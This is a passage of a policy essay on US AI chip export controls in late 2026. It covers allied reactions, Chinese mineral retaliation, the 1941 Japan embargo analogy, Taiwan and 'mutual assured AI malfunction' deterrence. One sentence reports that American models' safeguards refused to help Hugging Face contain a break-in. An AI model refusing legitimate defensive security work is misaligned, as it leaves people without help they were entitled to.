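*Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Singapore's ministries said they were studying the measure and exploring "trusted access" for local companies. They added that they did not condone companies using Singapore to get round other countries' export controls. But the distrust is mutual. The home affairs ministry has complained that American law enforcement did little to help Singapore's investigations, especially the one involving Super Micro.

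Malaysia has more at stake. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, worth about $30 billion. Within two days of the announcement, Malaysia's trade minister said data-centre operators should comply (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). He also asked Washington to clarify the requirements (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). When BIS listed Megaspeed and six related companies the following week, the Malaysian government told operators not to serve them.

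Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would let Washington require American companies to send the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States, but would not accept similar limits on Chinese or other foreign companies. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) quotes him as saying "we have no other choice" if the country wants to develop its semiconductor industry. Anwar was describing wider negotiations, and his refusal does not affect the November rule because that rule restricts chips going into Malaysia.

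Malaysia's experience shows why a friendly government may doubt an American assurance. Goujon and colleagues cite its October 2025 trade agreement as an example of Washington making such deals conditional on support for its export controls. Thirteen months later, BIS named Malaysia as a diversion risk. American officials could reply that they still suspected companies of sending chips through the region, despite its governments' agreements. Both views are reasonable, and together they explain why Malaysia faced licence requirements even though it had cooperated.

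Another grievance is the exemption for American companies, which spares Amazon, Microsoft and Google the licences that local operators need. Garekar expects this to create two tiers of operator in Singapore, and The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) warns that it could give American cloud companies an advantage in Thailand. The exemption has a security rationale, because American companies are easier to punish, but it revives the suspicion from CoCom that Washington writes its controls to help American business.

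Washington gave Brazil little explanation for making it ask permission to buy AI chips. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) suggests that the most likely reason is a data centre being built for TikTok at the port of Pecém. If so, the terms may have changed for every non-American buyer in Brazil because of one Chinese customer.

Suppliers can restrict sales more than the rules require. On 1 December, Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reported that Nvidia had told partners in Southeast Asia of a temporary halt to shipments, so even a company that might have got a licence had to wait.

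The effect on investment is uncertain so soon after the rule. A property consultant told Mustaffa that lenders had become more selective, especially about projects that depend on Chinese customers. An unnamed former project manager guessed that up to half of the capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia might never appear. According to *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026), Chinese companies dominate the region's rental market for computing, so some projects may fail for lack of customers even if their owners can still get chips. According to *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026), the region's professed neutrality is part of its appeal to American and Chinese investors. That appeal is weaker if an operator has to choose between American chips and large Chinese customers.

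### What buyers have announced and what they have bought

Huawei has sold hardly any AI chips abroad so far, which is evidence against the idea that distrust is driving buyers to China. Goujon and colleagues report that Huawei tried to sell small quantities in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia, but that the efforts "fizzled" under the threat of American retaliation. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to install 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend processors, but withdrew the remarks a day later.

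Fear of the US government is only part of what deters foreign buyers from Huawei. The company cannot meet demand in China, and its leading system in 2025 needed about 2.5 times as much electricity as Nvidia's for the same computing power. That is a serious drawback in countries where data centres already struggle to get power.

Many governments have instead announced national or "sovereign" AI projects, meant to give them computers and models they control. Woodward and Rogoyski collected examples up to mid-2026.

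| Buyer | Announced or under way | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | A five-gigawatt campus, and about $148 billion reportedly invested in AI at home and abroad since early 2024 | American chips and export conditions, including limits on cooperation with China |
| Saudi Arabia | More than $100 billion planned, for 2,200 megawatts of data centres | American technology rules |
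| European Union | A target of €200 billion, including four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each | Imported chips |
| India | Models for Indian languages and a supercomputer financed by the Emirates | Foreign money and chips |

Most of these figures are targets or planned spending, so they are a poor guide to how many chips have arrived. Even if the European Union builds all five sites, they will have about 500,000 chips in total. One American data centre, xAI's Colossus 2, already has about 550,000.

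The projects also do little to reduce dependence on the United States. In the Center for a New American Security's index of sovereign AI projects, about 70% had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. The index concluded that a country which builds its own data centres to avoid relying on American cloud companies mostly shifts its dependence to another part of the American industry.

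The move can still be worthwhile, because a government that owns its chips can keep running a model it has downloaded, whatever happens to Anthropic's online service. Such a government would have been protected against the order of June 2026, but not against the licences of November, because it would still need American permission to replace or expand its hardware.

Chinese models have done far better abroad than Chinese chips, but distrust explains only some of their success. Chinese developers already had the largest share of downloads from Hugging Face in 2025, before the June order. Price also attracts buyers. Goujon and colleagues report that the American company Coinbase nearly halved its AI spending, partly by sending routine work to cheaper Chinese models. Hugging Face used a Chinese model to contain a break-in in July 2026 because safeguards had stopped American models from helping.

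CEPA's *Mythos Danger False Alarm* argues that European and Asian customers are now looking for "less erratic" suppliers. That is plausible, and Goujon and colleagues also describe a backlash. But neither shows how many customers switched because of the order and how many would have switched anyway to save money.

A Chinese model is also only a partial hedge. Nobody can revoke a copy that a company has already downloaded, but Beijing could stop developers from publishing the next version. In July 2026, the United States was also reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski advise buyers to keep their own copies and the computers to run them.

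### How long buyers will lack an alternative

Supporters of the controls can reply that complaints matter little while buyers have no alternative to American suppliers, and for advanced AI chips they are right at present. A customer unhappy with Nvidia can turn to AMD or Google, but those are American companies under the same law. Goujon and colleagues expect Chinese cloud companies to have limited capacity to compete abroad through 2030. They calculate that Chinese factories could make enough processors for 1.2 million to more than 6 million Ascend chips in 2027, but that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory will keep the number of finished chips lower.

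The reply is weaker for models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is good enough for much ordinary work, and any company with suitable hardware can run it. It is a poorer substitute for the best American models in defending computer networks. In a British and American government test in July 2026, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, it never gained full control, while the best American models did so about 20 times. A hospital choosing a model to summarise documents therefore has an alternative to American models, but a national cyber-defence agency may not.

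The history of satellites and GPS suggests that buyers can take many years to leave a supplier they distrust. The first ITAR-free satellite flew six years after the 1999 law, although European companies already knew how to build satellites. Replacing American chips may take longer because chipmakers need tools that China cannot yet produce and that American law also covers in other countries. The November rule makes it harder for Southeast Asian countries to develop their own chips. Garcia Herrero notes that TSMC and Samsung now need licences to make chips designed there.

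Most buyers will therefore probably keep choosing American chips until at least 2030, even if they trust Washington less. But data-centre chips become outdated within about five years, so a company that buys from Nvidia in 2027 will have to choose again around 2032. If Huawei can then supply enough chips that run trained models adequately, many buyers won't need chips as good as Nvidia's best.

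## Retaliation and the risk of conflict

Most countries that resent American export controls can do little except look for other suppliers. China can also retaliate, because American factories depend on minerals that it refines. A target that cannot retaliate through trade may turn to force, as Japan did in 1941.

### What the Soviet Union could withhold and what China can

The Soviet Union sold the West mainly fuel, timber, gold and metals, which Western buyers could usually find elsewhere. When the United States tightened its export controls in the late 1940s, Moscow cut its shipments of manganese and chrome ore, which American steelmakers needed. The steelmakers bought more from countries such as India, South Africa and Turkey, and the United States kept its controls. Natural gas was harder to replace, but the buyers who came to depend on it were in Western Europe.

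China has chokepoints of its own. It produces 99% of the world's low-purity gallium, a metal used in chips and radar, and about 80% of its natural graphite, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). It also refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Some of them go into the small, powerful magnets in car motors and guided missiles. American companies imported only about $170 million of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2024, less than the price of one of ASML's EUV machines. But a missing magnet that costs a few dollars can stop a car factory, and a new refinery takes years to build.

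China learned how to use these chokepoints partly from the United States. It modelled its 2020 Export Control Law heavily on the American system, according to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*. The law allows China to retaliate against other countries' controls and covers foreign products with controlled Chinese components, as Kumar (2026) explains in *China is Armed for an Age of Protracted Economic Warfare*. In December 2024, after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

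### The rare-earth dispute of 2025

In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced very high tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Exports to every country slowed, and Ford had to close a Chicago car factory for a week. In mid-May, after the US Commerce Department issued guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips, China stopped exporting rare earths, according to CSIS.

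The United States responded by restricting exports of chip design software and ethane, which is used to make plastics and has no obvious military use. It also suspended licences it had already granted for machine tools and aviation equipment. In June the two governments agreed that China would license rare earth exports again and the United States would lift its new restrictions and allow H20 sales.

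The deal lasted about three months. In late September BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to affiliates of listed companies. China replied on 9 October with rules on five more rare earths and on foreign products containing Chinese ones. Under the strictest provision, a company in Germany might have needed Beijing's permission to sell a machine to an American customer if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the machine's value. The equivalent American threshold, known as the de minimis share, is 25% for most goods.

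Trump threatened a further 100% tariff, then met Xi Jinping in South Korea at the end of October and agreed to a truce. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists the main terms.

| Subject | China's side | The American side |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Suspend the October rules and issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite | Suspend the affiliates rule for a year |
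| Tariffs | Suspend retaliatory tariffs announced since March 2025 | Cut the tariffs imposed over fentanyl by 10 percentage points and keep higher ones suspended |
| Shipping | Lift sanctions on shipping companies | Suspend measures against Chinese shipbuilding for a year |
| Chip companies | End investigations of American chip companies | No matching step |
| Other promises | Buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year until 2028 and restrict fentanyl ingredients | No matching step |

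The list contains no change to the American limits on AI chips, so China's pressure had won relief from the newest restrictions but not from the main ones. The list also overstates what the United States got. The White House said the general licences meant the "de facto removal" of the controls China had imposed on minerals since 2023. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reported that rare-earth shipments a year later were still far below their pre-dispute level. In September 2026 Kumar also described a Chinese competition case against Nvidia as still open, although China had supposedly agreed to end such cases.

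### The truce in late 2026

Retaliation continued on a smaller scale during the truce. In June 2026 the United States added firms to its list of Chinese military companies. Two weeks later China restricted exports to ten American organisations, including the rare-earth producer MP Materials. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* describes the effect on China's magnet exports as largely symbolic.

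Trump and Xi met in May, September and November 2026. The September meeting made no progress on China's mineral restrictions, according to Fulco's *US Grapples With China-Linked Critical Minerals Shortfall Left Unresolved By Trump-Xi Summit*, but it extended the truce to 10 January 2027. On 9 November China extended its suspension of the October 2025 rules to the same date, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). BIS had already extended the suspension of its affiliates rule to that date.

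The next meeting, in Shenzhen, took place on 19 November, the day the American rule on remote access took effect. China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). But on 24 November the ministry extended its suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban to 27 January 2027. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) noted that a separate ban on sales to American military users stayed in force.

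Beijing could have retaliated by letting the suspension expire. It chose not to, although the American rule threatened a large part of its computing. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented foreign data centres would provide nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that Beijing keeps "a re-escalation switch" in case Washington goes further. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

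### Trade expectations theory

Scholars have long disagreed about whether trade makes war less likely. Snyder's *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* (2015) summarises the two main views. Liberals think trade promotes peace because war would interrupt it. Realists think dependence makes a state vulnerable, so it may try to seize the resources and markets it needs. Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (2014) argues that trade can have either effect, depending on how a state expects its future trade to go. A state that expects good trade to continue has reason to keep the peace, while one that expects to be cut off has more reason to act before the loss weakens it.

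The logic can be written as a comparison, where *p* is the chance that trade continues:

value of peace = *p* × gain from trade − (1 − *p*) × loss from a cut-off

In an invented example, a state might value continued trade at 10, a cut-off at −100 and war at −30. If the probability of continued trade, *p*, is 0.95, the expected value of peace is 4.5. If *p* falls to 0.8, that value is −12, which is still better than war. At 0.5, it is −45, and the state prefers to fight. Current trade can therefore stay the same while the reason for peace disappears.

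China's leaders have some reason for pessimism. According to CSIS, the United States added an average of ten Chinese companies a year to the Entity List from 2014 to 2018, and 264 in 2024. American attempts to reduce dependence on China may in turn alarm Beijing. Copeland calls this kind of process a "trade-security spiral".

Copeland examined 40 periods of great-power crisis or war between 1790 and 1991, and claims support for the theory in 86.7% of the relevant cases. Benjamin Fordham objected in a 2016 roundtable (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*) that the sample includes only crises, wars and the periods leading up to them. It leaves out rivals that managed their disputes peacefully, such as Britain and the United States after 1896. The theory may therefore explain how some wars began without showing how often a state that fears a cut-off goes to war.

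### The oil embargo on Japan

People most often compare the chip controls with the 1941 oil embargo on Japan. The United States began restricting exports to Japan in 1940, alarmed by Japan's war in China and its growing alliance with Nazi Germany. *The hidden danger in Trump’s trade war* (2025) describes how the restrictions began with raw materials for the Japanese military and grew to include a freeze on Japanese funds and an embargo on oil.

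Japan bought about 80% of its oil from the United States. After its troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, President Roosevelt froze its assets, and the British and Dutch authorities took similar steps. By August almost no oil was arriving. Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told the emperor that stocks would last about two years, or eighteen months in a war. He thought Japan should therefore fight early, though he was not sure it would win. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December and soon seized the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

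This sequence fits Copeland's theory well. ChinaTalk's *How the Drive for Autarchy Caused WWII*, an interview about Nicholas Mulder's book *The Economic Weapon*, uses the phrase "temporal claustrophobia" for the fear that time is running out. Japan's leaders had a deadline because every month of waiting left the fleet with less fuel.

Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt meant to cut off all oil to Japan. Jonathan Utley argued in *Going to War with Japan* (1985) that Roosevelt wanted to let some oil through, but officials such as Dean Acheson refused to release the money for it. Waldo Heinrichs, in *Threshold of War* (1988), thought the policy was more deliberate and partly meant to stop Japan from attacking the Soviet Union. Copeland also stresses the Soviet Union, which Japan's leaders saw as a growing long-term threat.

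Scholars also disagree about how much the embargo explains Japan's decision to go to war. Japan had been fighting a full-scale war in China since 1937 and was already expanding southwards. Eri Hotta's *Japan 1941* (2013) emphasises leaders who privately doubted the war but would not take responsibility for stopping it. In the roundtable by McAllister and colleagues, Fordham points out that assassinations had helped bring uncompromising men to power. Other leaders facing the same embargo might have withdrawn from China. So the embargo probably explains the timing of Japan's attack better than its willingness to fight.

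Utley's account is relevant to chip controls because it suggests that officials can make a restriction harsher than their president intended. In November 2026 Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, told The Straits Times that American agencies had "different practices". A rival that thinks the president has lost control of the policy may stop believing the president's assurances.

### Where the analogy with chips fails

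19FortyFive finds an "eerie echo" of 1930s Japan in today's China, while accepting that China is richer and has a much larger domestic economy. There are several other differences:

- **Stocks.** A navy burns its oil, but an AI chip works for years, so China has no date on which its existing data centres will stop.
- **Substitutes.** Japan had hardly any oil of its own. China makes AI chips, although they are weaker and too few.
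- **Scope.** The freeze of 1941 ended nearly all of Japan's trade with its main supplier. The chip controls cover a small part of a very large trade.
- **Demands.** Washington wanted Japan to withdraw from China. It has attached no comparable demand to the chip controls.
- **Other responses.** Japan could not do much harm to the American economy. China can withhold minerals, which gives it an option well short of war.
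- **Nuclear weapons.** Japan could hope for a limited war followed by a negotiated peace. Chinese and American leaders both have to consider nuclear escalation.

The events of November 2026 support this list. The United States tightened its controls, and China responded by issuing a warning and extending the truce. The analogy would be stronger if China's leaders thought that losing the AI competition would leave them permanently defenceless.

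### If China expects a decisive American lead

The argument that the controls could then provoke a conflict depends on what China's leaders believe, even if they are mistaken. It has five premises:

1. AI will soon give the leading state a decisive advantage, such as the ability to disable a rival's weapons.
2. The advantage will last, because the leader will use its AI to improve faster than others can catch up.
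3. The controls will keep China from reaching that level at about the same time.
4. The United States would use its advantage against China, whatever it now promises.
5. China has a better chance of preventing this by acting now than by waiting.

If China's leaders believed all five premises, they would have reason to take risks that no commercial loss could justify. The first four would make losing more damaging, and the fifth would create a deadline like the one Japan faced in 1941 as its oil stocks shrank.

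Beijing's behaviour is good evidence that it does not yet believe the first premise. Its AI plans emphasise spreading the technology through the economy. If it expected the next year or two of computing to settle the balance of power, it would be unlikely to leave 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called at the Shenzhen meeting for cooperation to keep AI under human control, which shows concern about AI but not panic about losing a race.

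The second premise has little support so far, because Chinese developers have matched each level of American capability within about fourteen months. The third became more plausible in November 2026, when the US government moved to restrict the rented computing that China had expected to rely on.

A Chinese official could find support for the fourth premise in American writing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain military superiority while limiting its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would then offer to share AI's benefits with countries that stopped opposing it. Amodei presented this as a way to protect democracy, but a Chinese reader could reasonably see it as a plan to make China submit.

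The fifth premise is the hardest to defend because it is unclear what early action would achieve. China could not capture data centres in Texas, and attacking them would risk nuclear war, though Taiwan is a much closer target.

### Taiwan's factories

TSMC makes most of its advanced chips in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Some Taiwanese leaders have called the island's chip industry a "silicon shield". China's electronics companies buy large numbers of Taiwanese chips, so a war would hurt them badly, and the United States has a strong reason to defend its supply.

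American export controls weaken one deterrent to a Chinese attack on Taiwan, which is China's own reliance on TSMC. If TSMC cannot make advanced AI chips for Chinese customers, China loses less when TSMC's factories stop. The United States would lose far more. Nvidia produces far more computing power than Huawei, but nearly all of its chips depend on TSMC, whose Arizona factory makes too few advanced chips to replace the Taiwanese ones. A blockade of Taiwan could therefore remove most of the American advantage in new chips, even if China captured no factories.

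This would help China less than it might seem, because American companies would keep the many chips they already have. The Netherlands and Japan would probably stop supplying and repairing chipmaking machines in China, and Huawei's output would fall.

China would gain little by capturing Taiwan's chip factories. Oil and farmland remain valuable after a conquest, as War on the Rocks notes about the Indonesian oilfields that Japan seized, but a chip factory needs foreign parts, software and engineers. ASML can also reportedly disable its machines in Taiwan remotely. So if China is tempted to act against the factories, the aim would be to deny them to the United States, much as the United States denies China the chips they make.

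Chips are unlikely to decide whether China attacks Taiwan. Beijing claimed the island decades before TSMC existed, and an invasion could fail with enormous losses. China's leaders would also consider whether the United States would fight. *Trump's Taiwan Gamble* argues that a deal-making approach makes American commitments look negotiable. After the Shenzhen meeting, Chinese state media reported that Trump had said the United States did not support Taiwanese independence, according to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026). If Beijing hopes to gain influence over Taiwan by negotiation, it has less reason to attack over chips.

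### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, expect the threat of sabotage by rivals to deter any state from trying to build AI powerful enough to dominate the others. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. If a state did try, its rivals might start with spying and covert tampering, then move to cyberattacks on power or cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centres.

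Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM roughly describes the current situation, and they want governments to make it more stable. They recommend building data centres away from cities, agreeing on how far each kind of sabotage would escalate a dispute, and allowing some inspection. They also support tracking AI chips to keep them from terrorists and rogue states. If MAIM worked, a state with fewer chips would have less reason to panic, since it could stop a rival without matching it.

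Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would work as nuclear deterrence does. A state can retaliate after a nuclear attack, which is hard to miss, but under MAIM it has to act before its rival succeeds and may have to guess when that will be. Satellite photographs don't show improvements in algorithms. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that intelligence agencies could miss a breakthrough or mistake an ordinary project for a dangerous one.

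David Abecassis argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that states would need clear limits well before AI began to improve itself, because they might have no time to react afterwards. RAND's *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) questioned whether sabotage would be as easy as the proposal assumes. A developer can keep copies of its model in several places, so a successful attack may delay the project by only weeks. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence does not require perfect information, and that large projects are hard to hide from spies.

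The reply makes a fair point about large data centres, but it doesn't address mistaken attacks. A government that strikes because it thinks its rival is about to win could start the war that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is meant to prevent. MAIM also needs believable assurances that developers who hold back won't be sabotaged, since a developer that expects sabotage anyway has no reason to hold back.

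### The case for keeping a rival weak

Many supporters of the controls think easing them would be more dangerous than keeping them. With more compute, China could build better weapons and hacking tools, and might be more confident of winning a war over Taiwan. On this view, keeping China weaker reduces the danger more than making it feel secure would.

They can also point to China's actions after the United States gave way in June 2025. China had learned that withholding rare earths worked, and in October it threatened much wider restrictions. In January 2026 it withheld rare earths from Japan, after Japan's prime minister spoke of a possible military response to an attack on Taiwan. CSIS reports that Chinese rare-earth shipments to Japan fell by 78% in the first two months.

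Kumar argues that China uses economic coercion to deny other countries capabilities as well as to respond to American pressure. If so, American restraint would not end it. CSIS is more hopeful, and thinks that undisciplined American controls have given China "license" to do the same. The October 2025 rules fit both accounts, because China wrote them in reply to the affiliates rule but made them far broader.

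Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 complicates the claim that a weaker rival is a safe one. Japan was much weaker than the United States, and it attacked partly because it expected to become weaker still. The danger from a weak state may depend on whether it is stable or believes it is losing its last chance to act. The chip controls seem to have left China closer to the stable case, since its chip industry is growing even though it trails.

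The warning that concessions encourage more threats is stronger, but it applies mainly to concessions that get nothing lasting in return. The United States can weaken China's threats by building its own rare earth refineries, as the Defense Department tried to do in 2025 by investing in MP Materials. Until those refineries are running, the United States can still ease a restriction in exchange for China easing one, without rewarding every new threat.

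### Making restraint believable

American governments have put much more effort into threats than into assurances. Pauly counted both in US National Security Strategy documents published since 1987 and found an average of thirteen times as many threats. He recommends ways to reduce the assurance dilemma, in which a stronger threat makes the promise of relief harder to believe. Among other things, a government can separate its demands, so that settling one dispute brings relief even if others continue, and show that it controls anyone who could spoil the deal. The defence bill before Congress would make that control harder to show, because it would limit what a president could promise on chips.

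Four practical measures might help, and most have some precedent.

| Measure | Precedent | Position on AI chips in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published limits | The computer limits of the 1990s | In force, but BIS can change them without notice |
| Fixed review dates | One-year expiry of foreign-policy controls under the 1979 export act | The truce has end dates, but the main chip limits have none |
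| Reciprocal lifting | The exchanges of June and November 2025 | Used for design software, the H20 and the affiliates rule |
| Chips in return for inspection | Conditions on supercomputer exports, and nuclear safeguards | A proposal |

A buyer can see from published limits what it may buy today. The limits would be more reassuring if the government also promised to give notice before tightening them or to cap what it would control. Sullivan's "small yard" was a promise of this kind, but it had no legal force, and the government expanded the controls.

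The effect of a fixed review date depends largely on what happens if nobody acts. Under the 1979 act, controls imposed for foreign-policy reasons expired after a year unless the president renewed them, which presidents usually did. Under the truce, by contrast, the restrictions return unless the two sides extend it. That gives both sides a reason to keep talking, but it also creates a crisis every few months. If a review ended a control unless officials publicly justified keeping it, the target would have better evidence that the control was not permanent.

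Lifting restrictions reciprocally requires the least trust, especially in small steps. If each side divides a concession worth 100 into ten parts, it can lose only about 10 before it sees the other cheating and stops. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, told AsiaOne that China had learned to keep its promises "step by step". This protects China, but American officials may see only delay. CSIS suggests that the two governments also negotiate common standards for adding items to control lists, listing and delisting companies, and checking who uses the goods.

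The most far-reaching option would be to supply chips in return for inspections. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons accept international inspections and are promised access to civilian nuclear technology. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes something similar for AI, in which countries that adopt safety rules would share in its benefits and others would face limits on chips. Chips would be harder to inspect than uranium, which can be weighed, because inspectors would have to find out what a data centre was computing without learning its secrets.

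Inspecting Chinese data centres would reassure only the United States. China fears what American companies are building, so a bargain would have to let inspectors into American data centres too to address that fear, and the US government has not offered this.
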